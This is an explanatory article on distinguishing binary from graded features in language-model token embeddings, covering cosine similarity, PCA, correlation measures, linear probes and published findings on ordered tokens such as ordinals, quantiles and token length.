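# Telling a binary feature from a graded one in learned token embeddings: PCA, cosine similarity and their pitfalls

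## What are token embeddings, and how would a binary or a graded feature appear in them?

A token embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a language model looks up for one token. Tokens are the units into which a tokenizer splits text, such as whole words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often more than a hundred thousand, and one learned vector for each, usually several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix. For each token in a text, the model retrieves the matching row, and the later layers build on it.

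Researchers examine these rows to find out what the model has learnt about the things tokens stand for. Many tokens have a natural order, such as number words, clothing sizes, school grades and star ratings. A model might store the underlying property as a scale, with a separate place for each token, or only as a division into two groups, such as small and large. Researchers usually use cosine similarity and principal component analysis (PCA) to tell which, but either method can make a scale look like two groups.

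### How the rows get their values

The numbers in a token embedding are learned during training, not set by hand. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, gives every word a random vector, then shifts each one towards the vectors of words that occur nearby and away from those of words that do not (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A language model learns its token embeddings as a by-product of predicting the next token. After each prediction, gradient descent adjusts the model's numbers in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable.

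Most language models also have a vector for each token at the output, where the model scores every candidate for the next position. Press and Wolf (2016) show in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* that, under plain gradient descent, each training step changes every row of the output matrix but only one row of the input matrix, that of the token just read. The input rows of rare words are therefore updated only a few times, which is one way token frequency affects the geometry of the embeddings. Some models use a single matrix for both input and output, in which case every row changes at every step, mostly as an output row would.

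The input and output matrices differ greatly in practice. In two recurrent language models, Press and Wolf ranked word pairs by cosine distance in each matrix and correlated the rankings. The correlations between the input and output matrices were only 0.13 and 0.16. The shared matrix correlated more strongly with the output matrix (0.65 and 0.77) than with the input matrix (0.31 and 0.45). These were small networks of a kind no longer used, but the argument about updates depends only on the lookup and the scoring step, which current models still have. "The embedding" of a token is therefore ambiguous until the analyst names the matrix. From here on, it means the input row, which is also the output row in a model with a shared matrix.

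The labels an analyst uses to sort tokens are not part of training, so the distinction they describe can affect the embeddings only through the text. *Context Staircase* (2026) studies this in a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 36 billion tokens. It compares how similar tokens' embeddings are with how similar their typical next tokens are. Early in training, the geometry of the embeddings mainly reflected these next tokens, and further structure appeared later. So if different words follow "tiny" and "huge", their embeddings should move apart, and a word whose pattern of next words is intermediate may end up between them.

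### Coordinates and directions

Take three invented tokens, *low*, *mid* and *high*, with embeddings of just two numbers:

- *low* = (3, 1)
- *mid* = (3, 7)
- *high* = (9, 7)

*Low* and *mid* have the same value on the first coordinate, and *high* has a different one. On the second coordinate, *mid* and *high* share a value and *low* differs. Anyone who read the coordinates one at a time would report two yes/no properties that split the tokens at different places.

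A direction is a vector of length one that may combine all the coordinates. A token's position along it is the dot product of the token's vector and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the three tokens sit at 2.83, 7.07 and 11.31, so the same vectors now form a scale with equal steps of 4.24.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to prefer directions to individual coordinates. Applying a random invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, would completely change the coordinates but leave the model's behavior the same. The paper therefore treats a feature as a direction together with an amount.

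A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, allows less freedom than that. Most current transformers repeatedly divide their internal vectors by a measure of length, a step called RMSNorm. Rotations preserve length, so *SliceGPT* (2024) can rotate a network's internal vectors without changing its output. *ARO* (2026) explains that the output stays exactly the same when the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head. An older step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such networks can be rewritten in the RMSNorm form. Rotations also preserve every dot product and angle, whereas stretches can change them. For example, doubling the second coordinate changes the cosine between *low* and *mid* from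 0.66 to 0.72. If stretches were as free as rotations, cosines between embeddings would be arbitrary.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites findings that particular coordinate axes acquire unusual statistics during training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes. Such an axis may be worth examining, but it need not be related to the label.

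### One feature inside an embedding

For a chosen set of tokens, write each embedding as

e = m + s·v + n

Here m is a vector that all the chosen tokens share, v is the direction of the feature, s is the token's position along v, and n is the remainder specific to that token. Elhage and colleagues write a representation as a sum over many features, each contributing an amount times a direction. Here only one feature has its own term, s·v. The others are part of m if the tokens have them in common, and part of n otherwise. The split between m and s·v is partly a convention, because adding a constant to every s and subtracting the same multiple of v from m leaves the sum unchanged. The natural choice is to make s average zero over the chosen tokens.

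*LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for pairs of tokens in the input matrices of eight recent models. For a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine is close to the squared length of their mean, so the part common to the whole vocabulary is roughly 13 to 17 per cent of a token's length. Ten tokens of one kind, such as number words, presumably share more, because m then also includes what is common to that kind.

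The remainder n is usually long. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost at right angles to one another, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that training largely preserves this, except possibly in models that share one matrix for input and output. A feature can be obvious along v but undetectable in the cosine between one pair of tokens. Suppose n has length 1 and points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions. Its typical component along v is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two groups at s = −0.1 and s = +0.1 would then be about a dozen times that far apart along v, but the analyst does not know v. The feature shifts the cosine between two tokens by only about 0.01, which is less than the 0.016 by which random remainders typically shift it.

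Suppose ten invented tokens, t1 to t10, have labels 1 to 10. A feature is binary if s takes two values, so that tokens differ along v only by group. It is graded if s rises with the label through many ordered positions. The steps need not be equal, and a scale with one wide gap in the middle comes close to a binary feature. The tokens could also form several ordered groups, or a curve, which needs a second direction besides v.

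| Arrangement | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | t7 | t8 | t9 | t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Three ordered groups | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve, along v | −1 | −0.94 | −0.77 | −0.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 |
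| Curve, second direction | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0 |

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) derives the evenly spaced row for a model that learns only which of two neighbouring items comes first. The derivation assumes that neighbours must lie at least a margin γ apart along a fixed direction, and that training favours short vectors. Any part of an embedding off that direction adds length without increasing the margin, so the shortest solution puts all the items on one line, centred on zero, with neighbours exactly γ apart. With ten items and γ = 1, this is the graded row above, with the remainder n equal to zero. A language model's embeddings must also support thousands of other predictions, so we shouldn't expect their remainder to be zero.

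### Centring, dot products and principal components

Centring means subtracting the average vector of the chosen tokens from each of them. The average of *low*, *mid* and *high* is (5, 5), so centring them leaves (−2, −4), (−2, 2) and (4, 2). In the formula, centring removes m and the average of the remainders.

The Gram matrix is the table of all pairwise dot products among a set of vectors. Jurafsky and Martin point out a defect of the dot product as a measure of similarity, which is that it tends to be larger for longer vectors. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

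| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product, centred | Cosine, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *low*, *mid* | 16 | 0.66 | −4 | −0.32 |
| *mid*, *high* | 76 | 0.88 | −4 | −0.32 |
| *low*, *high* | 34 | 0.94 | −16 | −0.80 |

Centring changes the two ends of the scale from the most similar pair to the least similar. Both calculations are correct, because the raw cosine compares the directions of two embeddings from zero, while the centred cosine compares their departures from the group average. Some cosines are always negative after centring because the centred vectors add up to zero.

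Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the centred vectors vary most (PC1), then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it (PC2), and so on. A token's position along a component is its score. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that PCA amounts to a singular value decomposition of the centred matrix X, which has one row per token:

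X = U L Aᵀ

The columns of A are the component directions, L is a diagonal matrix of the singular values, which are non-negative and in decreasing order, and the product UL contains the scores. For the three tokens, the singular values are 6 and 3.46. PC1 is (1, 1)/√2, with scores −4.24, 0 and 4.24. PC2 is (1, −1)/√2, with scores 1.41, −2.83 and 1.41. The squared singular values, 36 and 12, add up to the total variation of 48, so PC1 accounts for 36/48, or 75 per cent, of the variance.

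The sign of a component is arbitrary, so it means nothing that high labels fall at the positive end. The direction (−1, −1)/√2 would serve equally well as PC1 and would turn the scores into 4.24, 0 and −4.24. Jolliffe and Cadima also explain that the columns of U are eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix. In this example, its non-zero eigenvalues are the same 36 and 12. PCA and centred cosine similarity can therefore be computed from the same table of dot products, but only PCA keeps the vectors' lengths.

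A principal component can reflect a graded feature or a grouping. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. PC1 accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variance and reflects overall size, which is graded. PC2 accounts for 16.7 per cent and reflects shape, and a compact cluster thought to be a single species lies towards one end of it. They also mention that some software divides each variable by its standard deviation before running PCA. That is a poor default for embeddings because the result then depends on the raw coordinates, so a harmless rotation of the model would change the components.

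*A Guide for Sparse PCA* writes PCA as X = TPᵀ + E, or scores times directions plus an error term. With a single component, this has the same form as e − m = s·v + n, but the PC1 scores estimate s only if PC1 is close to v. PCA ignores labels and finds the direction of greatest variance, which is close to v only if s produces more spread along v than the remainders produce in any other direction. With ten tokens and long remainders, this may not hold.

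An analyst has the labels and PC1 scores of t1 to t10 and wants to know whether the model stores one step or ten positions. If the remainders are negligible and PC1 coincides with v, PC1's share of the variance can't distinguish the two, because it is 100 per cent in both the binary and graded rows of the table. The spacing of the scores can. In the binary case, t1 and t5 have the same score and the whole difference falls between t5 and t6, whereas in the graded case t5 is as far from t4 as it is from t6.

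## How is a feature read by sorting, comparing and correlating?

To read a feature from token embeddings, researchers usually choose tokens and a label, sort the tokens by the label, tabulate their pairwise cosine similarities, run PCA, plot the scores against the label, and then compute a correlation. The plot comes closest to showing how many distinct positions the tokens occupy. The correlation reduces that plot to a single number, which can be high whether the tokens form two groups or a graded scale.

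### Choosing and sorting the tokens

An item has its own row in the embedding matrix only if it is a single token. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compared embeddings with survey ratings of 360 words and had to drop 59 that were not single tokens in their models. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* keeps such words and averages the vectors of their tokens.

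The items should also have the same written form. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Neel Nanda's blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* (2023) gives "begins with a space" as an example of a strongly represented binary feature. If t1 to t5 began with a space and t6 to t10 did not, the tokens could form two groups because of the space rather than the label.

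Using the labels 1 to 10 assumes that every step is equal. Clothing sizes, for example, could be labelled 1, 2 and 3 or by chest measurement in centimetres, and scores that are evenly spaced against one set of labels may be unevenly spaced against the other.

Sorting the tokens by label rearranges the table of cosines without changing their values. If the tokens form two groups that match the label, sorting gathers the high cosines into two squares along the diagonal. This helps because people notice squares and gradients far more easily than scattered cells, but it also makes it easy to keep rearranging the tokens until a pattern appears.

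The analyst must fix the order before looking at the vectors, because sorting by the measured values creates a correlation even in random data. If someone draws ten random numbers from a normal distribution, sorts them by size and numbers them 1 to 10, they will correlate with their numbering at 0.96 on average. Trying several plausible labels, or moving a doubtful token to where it seems to fit, is a milder form of the same error.

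A match is informative when the analyst fixes the order in advance. Ten tokens can split into two groups of five in 126 ways, only one of which puts labels 1 to 5 together. If all the splits were equally likely, that one would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who tried ten different orders could have up to a 10 in 126 chance, or about 8 per cent, of finding a match by chance.

### Reading the cosine table

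Suppose the part m that all ten tokens share has length 5 and lies at right angles to the feature direction v, and suppose the remainders are zero. With the binary and graded positions given earlier, t1 then has these cosines with the other nine tokens:

| Feature | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | t7 | t8 | t9 | t10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
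| Graded | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The full table for the binary feature has two squares of 1.00 on the diagonal and 0.92 everywhere else. For the graded feature, the cosines fall steadily with distance from the diagonal, and no boundary separates t5 from t6.

Real tables are harder to read because the remainders lower every off-diagonal cosine by varying amounts. A long shared part also shrinks the differences between cosines, so the two groups above differ by only 0.08. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that, in almost all the models it examines, most cosines between input embeddings are positive, sometimes by a wide margin. Centring removes the shared part and makes the contrast clearer, but it can turn the table for a graded feature into two blocks.

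### Plotting the scores

When the remainders are negligible, a plot of scores against labels shows a binary feature as two flat rows with a jump between them, and a graded feature as a rising line. Long remainders add noise to both patterns, and with only ten points, a noisy step can look much like a noisy slope.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* follows this procedure with small transformers trained to order neighbouring items. With 15 items, the PC1 scores correlated with true rank at 0.96. The paper also applies the procedure to internal vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. There, the order of the digits 0 to 9 appeared on PC2 (correlation about 0.81) rather than PC1, because the token "0" lay far from the other digits along PC1.

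Other features may vary more than the one of interest, so the paper also reports the best correlation among the first three principal components. This is sensible, but it means using the label to help choose the direction. The best of three chance correlations is also larger, on average, than a single one.

### Why two groups correlate with ten labels at 0.87

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. It multiplies the two variables' deviations from their means for each token, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

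For the binary feature, t1 to t5 have a score of −1 and t6 to t10 have a score of +1. The scores average zero and the labels average 5.5, so the calculation has three parts:

- The labels deviate from their mean by −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5, and the squares of these deviations add up to 82.5.
- The squared scores add up to 10.
- In the upper group, the products are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 12.5. In the lower group both factors are negative, so the products are the same and the total is 25.

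The correlation is therefore

r = 25 / √(82.5 × 10) = 25 / 28.72 = 0.87

The tokens occupy only two positions, yet the score accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in the labels (r² = 0.76). This is because most of the variance is between the two groups, and the score captures all of that part.

The same steps work for any even number N of evenly spaced labels split in the middle. The deviations in the upper half run from 1/2 to (N − 1)/2 and add up to N²/8, so the products total N²/4. The squared deviations of the labels add up to N(N² − 1)/12, and the squared scores to N. Hence

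r = (N²/4) / √(N × N(N² − 1)/12) = (√3/2) × N/√(N² − 1)

As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the correlation approaches √3/2, or 0.866. It is 0.894 for four labels, 0.870 for ten and 0.866 for a hundred. Adding more tokens therefore barely lowers the correlation that a binary feature can produce.

Uneven groups give lower values. Harshvardhan and Ranjan (2026), in *smartcor*, a paper on software for choosing correlation measures, give the formula for a variable with two values, known as the point-biserial correlation, and prove that it equals the Pearson correlation:

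r = (difference between the group means / standard deviation) × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of tokens in one group, and the means and standard deviation are those of the labels. With labels 1 to 10, the group means differ by 5 wherever the cut falls, and the standard deviation is 2.87. The correlation is 0.85 for a cut after the fourth token, 0.80 after the third, 0.70 after the second, and 0.52 after the first. So a feature that only splits the tokens into groups of three and seven can have what many readers would regard as a strong correlation with a ten-point scale.

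For ten evenly spaced labels, 0.87 is also the highest correlation that a score with exactly two values can reach. This ceiling depends on how the labels are distributed. *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions* gives 0.798 for a normal variable and the same variable split in two at the median. A correlation above the ceiling rules out a score with exactly two values, but other groupings are still possible. If many evenly spaced labels fall into k equal groups with evenly spaced scores, the correlation approaches √(1 − 1/k²), which is 0.94 for three groups and 0.97 for four. The correlation of 0.96 for 15 items is therefore too high for exactly two values, where the ceiling is 0.866, but it is not enough to rule out four groups.

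A scale can also give a correlation of 0.87. If the ten tokens sit one unit apart along PC1 and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 units, the correlation is typically near that value. The same correlation is therefore compatible with both a perfect step and a noisy scale. A high correlation shows that tokens with higher labels tend to have higher scores, but not that the model stores a scale.

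### Rank correlation does not help

Correlating ranks is a natural remedy, since the question is about order, but it leaves the correlation at 0.87. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, as Harshvardhan and Ranjan explain. For the binary feature, the five tokens tied at −1 share the average rank 3, and the five tied at +1 share the average rank 8. These ranks are the old scores stretched and shifted, which doesn't change the correlation.

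Kendall's tau-b compares tokens in pairs instead. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have one token in each group and agree with the label order, 20 tie on the score, and none disagree. Tau-b is therefore 25/√(25 × 45), or about 0.75. This value is lower, but it depends on exact ties, which real embeddings almost never have.

Even tiny variation within a group breaks the ties, and rank measures then treat it like any other difference. Suppose the lower group has scores from −1.02 to −0.98 and the upper group from 0.98 to 1.02, in steps of 0.01, and the scores within each group happen to rise with the label. The gap between the groups is 196 times the step within them, yet both rank correlations are exactly 1.

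| Arrangement of the ten scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact groups | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Two tight groups, in order within each | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three ordered groups | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Curve, along v | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even scale | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the order within the two tight groups is random, Spearman correlation averages 0.76 and can range from 0.52 to 1. Whatever the order, ranking discards the spacing between scores, which is the evidence that distinguishes two groups from a graded scale. The analyst also can't choose a measure based on the type of variable, because the analysis is meant to find out whether the score is two-valued or continuous.

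### Directions found with and without the label

Unlike PCA, a linear probe uses the labels. It is a regression that finds a direction w and a constant b that bring w·e + b as close as possible to each token's label. PC1 could easily have been unrelated to the label, so a match between them is informative. The probe's direction is fitted to match the labels as closely as the vectors allow, even if the tokens differ very little along it. With ten tokens and thousands of coordinates, a probe can almost always match even shuffled labels exactly.

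A linear probe can succeed on a direction that carries a small share of the variance, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows. The researchers passed pairs of numbers through networks and used a linear probe to recover each pair from the output. With an untrained network with random weights, recovery was almost perfect once the network was about 100 units wide. They then reversed the regression to measure how much of the output's variance the two numbers explained. At a width of 1,024, the numbers explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the random network and 99 per cent in a network trained to make them recoverable, with a penalty on large weights. The probe did equally well on both networks. The experiment used simulated data, not token embeddings, but the same arithmetic applies to embeddings.

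*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a linear probe as a test of whether information is linearly decodable, a narrower question than whether it is present. It also describes how researchers use control tasks to separate what the vectors contain from what the probe could have learned by itself.

Researchers can also define the direction from a few tokens and then examine the others. Kozlowski and colleagues did this for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. They then projected 301 words onto each direction. In the Gemma 3 models, the correlations between the projections and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

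In the ten-token example, the equivalent is to draw a direction from t1 to t10 and look only at t2 to t9. The method doesn't force those eight tokens to spread out, so their positions are better evidence about spacing than positions along a direction fitted to all ten. But a direction drawn from a single pair is unreliable because it also contains the remainders of t1 and t10. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. Kozlowski and colleagues' correlations show that the directions are meaningful, but they are low enough to be compatible with either a noisy scale or noisy groups.

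### Nanda's token-length direction

Nanda fitted a linear regression from the embeddings of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to the number of characters in each token. After he removed odd tokens, such as one made of 512 spaces, the regression recovered length "very cleanly". He concluded that length is a numerical, or graded, feature, in which adding the same direction leads from three characters to four and from four to five, rather than a categorical one with a separate cluster for each length.

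The good fit does show that the embeddings contain information about length, since overfitting is unlikely with so many more tokens than coordinates. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, later confirmed this on tokens they had not used for fitting. Their mean squared error was 0.35 for LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, and 9.48 for Word2vec embeddings. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.6 and 3 characters. Because they used a small non-linear network, their result doesn't show whether the lengths lie on a line.

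A good linear fit doesn't settle that either. Imagine that all tokens with k characters sit at a single point u_k, and that the points for different lengths are unit vectors at right angles to one another. This is purely categorical storage, in which a length of 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 12. Now take the direction

w = 1·u₁ + 2·u₂ + 3·u₃ + …

The dot product of w with u_k is exactly k, so the fitted values are evenly spaced. The regression created this spacing by giving each cluster the weight required to produce it. Moving from u₃ along w until the fitted value reaches 4 does not lead to u₄. With ten such points, w accounts for only one-ninth of the variance, the same as any other direction within the space they span. Testing on new tokens would not expose the problem, because a new five-character token would also be at u₅.

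Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined the embedding matrix of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They averaged the embeddings of tokens by length, from 1 to 14 characters, and ran PCA on the averages. In this model, the lengths formed a roughly circular pattern on PC1 and PC2 and oscillated along PC3, and these three components together held 70 per cent of the variance. In the comments on Nanda's earlier post, one reader had given a reason to expect a line instead, arguing that a model often needs the combined length of several tokens, and that adding positions along a line is much simpler than looking up every pair of lengths in a table.

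The same researchers also fitted a probe to predict a related quantity, the number of characters so far in the current line of text, from the model's internal vectors. It reached an R² of 0.985, but the counts lay on a twisting curve that needed six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. An ordered curve is still graded, because neighbouring counts have neighbouring positions, so Nanda may have been right that length is not a set of unrelated clusters. But the regression could not show that the model stores length along a single direction with equal steps.

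A fitted direction also doesn't show that the model uses the label. Longer tokens tend to be rarer, and *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) describes token length as highly correlated with frequency, so a direction fitted to length may partly reflect frequency. The direct test is to change the embeddings along the direction and observe the model's behavior. One of Nanda's readers removed the length direction from Pythia-70m, a small language model that can predict where lines of fixed width should break, and found little or no effect on those predictions. Adding to the direction made no significant difference either. Another commenter replied that in a different model, intervening on the length direction had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters. Both suggested that a model might have several directions for length, in which case a regression would return one combination of them,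 and removing it could leave enough of the others for the model to use.

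## What has been found in the embeddings of ordered tokens: lines, or groups?

The embeddings of ordered tokens can form a line, split into groups, or do both. In several language models, number tokens are arranged along one direction by the size of the number and also separate by a yes/no property, such as whether the number is written in digits or in words. The arrangement depends on what the model has to predict, the written form of the tokens, and the distinctions in the training data.

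### Learning an order from neighbours

The clearest example of a line comes from the experiment in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, which adapts a test that psychologists have used with children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. The subject learns that A comes before B and B before C, and must then infer that A comes before C. A one-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on the 28 comparisons between neighbours in a list of 15 items (14 pairs, each in both directions). It then had to judge the other 182 comparisons, between items further apart. Each item was an arbitrary token, and no input stated its rank.

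This task can also be solved without a line. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes two algorithms. One works out the rank of every item in advance, then compares the two ranks. The other stores only neighbouring pairs and steps along the order from one item until it reaches the other item or an end. Under simple assumptions about noise, the first algorithm makes fewer errors on distant pairs than on close ones, while the second makes more.

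Transformers usually show the first pattern. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a model trained on neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items was more accurate on pairs that were further apart and on pairs that included the first or last item. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) reports both effects in language models fine-tuned on an order of sports teams. However, fully fine-tuned models did better on items late in the order, not at both ends, when the order was taken from poker.

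Better accuracy at long distances doesn't prove that a model stores a scale. Suppose a model encodes only which half of the order each of t1 to t10 belongs to, and answers at random when both tokens come from the same half. Only one of the nine neighbouring pairs crosses the middle, so the model would get 56 per cent of them right on average. It would get 83 per cent right at a distance of four, and 100 per cent from five onwards. The advantage of end items is more informative, because this model would do equally well on all ten tokens, each of which has five partners in the other half.

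The embeddings of the 15 items give more direct evidence. Before training, their PC1 scores had almost no relation to rank. When accuracy on the distant pairs peaked, the scores rose steadily with rank (the correlation of 0.96 mentioned earlier). The model's confidence in an answer also grew with the difference in rank, even where accuracy had reached its ceiling. A model that encoded only which half each item belonged to would have been at chance on pairs within a half, so it could not have reached that ceiling. The tokens must therefore differ by more than their group, although accuracy alone doesn't show that they differ along a single line.

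Accuracy on distant pairs and PC1's share of the variance rose together, well after the model had mastered the training pairs, and then both declined. The 0.96 comes from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on distant pairs. An analyst who examined a later checkpoint would have found a weaker scale, even though the model had learned from the same comparisons.

### Why the ends of the line stretch

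The paper's derivation of an evenly spaced line, described earlier, assumes that training favours short vectors. In the small transformers, this pressure comes from weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights. There is a short way to see why the gaps must be equal if neighbours have to be at least γ apart. When the positions s average zero, the sum of their squares is

Σ sᵢ² = (1/N) × Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ)²

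where N is the number of items and the second sum runs over all pairs. The distance between two items is the sum of the gaps between them. Narrowing any gap therefore shortens some of these distances and lengthens none, so at the minimum every gap is exactly γ.

On the measured line, the middle ranks bunch together and the two end items lie beyond the trend. The constraints alone cannot explain this unevenness. The paper attributes it to them on the grounds that an end item has one neighbour and a middle item has two, so the ends can move outwards more easily. But the end items also have only one neighbour each in the problem just solved, and its solution has equal gaps. With three items and γ = 1, the positions −1, 0 and 1 meet both constraints and have a sum of squares of 2. Moving the ends out to −1.2 and 1.2 raises the sum to 2.88.

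The argument is right, though, that widening an end gap adds least to the sum of squares. In an evenly spaced line, widening the k-th gap raises the sum at a rate of k(N − k)γ. With ten items and γ = 1, the rate is 9 for either end gap and 25 for the middle gap. The argument doesn't identify a benefit from wider gaps, but the training loss can provide one. The small transformers were trained to minimise cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. A wider gap therefore always lowers the loss slightly, and the line should widen most at its ends, where widening adds least to the sum of squares.

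A small calculation shows the effect. Each neighbouring pair among t1 to t10 has a loss of log(1 + e^(−gap)), and a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of squared positions favours short vectors. At the minimum, the gaps from either end to the middle are 2.44, 1.85, 1.57, 1.43 and 1.38. The end gaps are 1.77 times the middle one, yet the positions still correlate with the label at 0.997. An ordinary training loss is therefore enough to stretch the ends, but it may not be the whole cause in the small transformers, because the calculation leaves out their attention and other layers.

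Neither version of the argument explains why the order faded. As the paper acknowledges, both describe the optimal arrangement, not how the embeddings change during training.

### Lines in models trained on text and medical records

Models trained on ordinary text show less regular lines. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) ran PCA on embedding rows from eight versions of ALBERT, an older family of language models. In all eight, the words "first" to "seventh" appeared in the right order along PC1. The gaps between neighbouring words shrank as the numbers rose, and "eighth", "ninth" and "tenth" were generally close together and often out of order. The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were always in order, with the shortest gap between "hundred" and "thousand".

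Both results fit a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios take up equal distances. A thousand is ten times a hundred, but a million is a thousand times a thousand, so the step from "thousand" to "million" is three times as long as the step from "hundred" to "thousand". In natural logarithms, the step from "first" to "second" is 0.69 and the step from "ninth" to "tenth" is only 0.11. Remainders of about 0.1 would therefore scramble the last few ordinals but leave the first few in order.

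Token frequency could also contribute to the crowding. Wennberg and Henter suggest it as a possible reason why larger numbers lie closer together. When they plotted all the numbers from 1 to 100, the points formed a horseshoe, a shape that can arise from co-occurrence alone. Round numbers lay nearer the middle of the plot than their neighbours did.

Frequency is a less likely explanation in health-record models because of how their designers define tokens. Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, trained a model called ETHOS to predict the next event in hospital records. For each test result, one token names the measurement, such as blood pressure, and a quantile token, from Q1 to Q10, shows which tenth of all results the value falls into. The ten quantile tokens should therefore be about equally common. PCA placed their embeddings in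 order from Q1 to Q10, although the model had to learn that order from the records.

The gaps were uneven, with Q4, Q5 and Q6 closer together than Q9 and Q10. Renc and colleagues suggest that differences among average values matter less clinically than differences among very high ones. The cause could also be purely statistical. If a measurement follows a bell curve, its highest tenth covers a much wider range than the tenths near the middle. The average values in Q9 and Q10 are then 0.71 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.25 for Q5 and Q6. Embeddings that tracked the measured values, not the quantile numbers, would show the same unevenness. They would also have a wide gap between Q1 and Q2, unless low values vary less than high ones.

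ETHOS also has tokens for the time between events, and their embeddings were also in order, but closer together at the ends instead of farther apart. The two shortest intervals had similar embeddings, and so did the two longest.

*Representation Before Training* (Lee, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used the same hospital database and divided each measurement into 100 quantiles. The embeddings of the 100 tokens again traced an ordered path. A linear classifier could also recover clinical reference ranges, which separate normal from abnormal results, with 93 to 97 per cent accuracy. A plain scale would allow this too, because a cut anywhere along a line separates the tokens below it from those above it. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the embeddings form groups with abrupt changes at the clinical boundaries.

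The broadest evidence of order in the embedding rows of ordinary words comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who found that words' positions along antonym directions correlate with human ratings. The correlations were somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters than in Gemma 3 models. Each rating is an average over about 24 people, so the ratings are graded.

They also tested whether the positions affect the models' answers. They moved a word's embedding along one direction by 35 per cent of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving a word along one scale also changed the model's answers on related scales, by about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. The models therefore use these positions. But every shift was the same size, so the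 experiment cannot show whether the answers change gradually or flip at a threshold.

### Groups that cut across the order

Tokens with a natural order can also form groups unrelated to that order. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After each plus sign, the model had to output the most recent even number. Its embeddings had only two coordinates, so a plot shows them in full without PCA.

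The rule depends on parity (whether a number is even or odd), and the embeddings were grouped accordingly. The six even numbers were spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers were bunched in the centre, and the plus sign was far from both. The spread among the even numbers need not reflect their order by size. The model has to distinguish the even numbers to output the right one, but it doesn't have to represent 8 as larger than 6. It never has to output an odd number, so the odd numbers can lie very close together.

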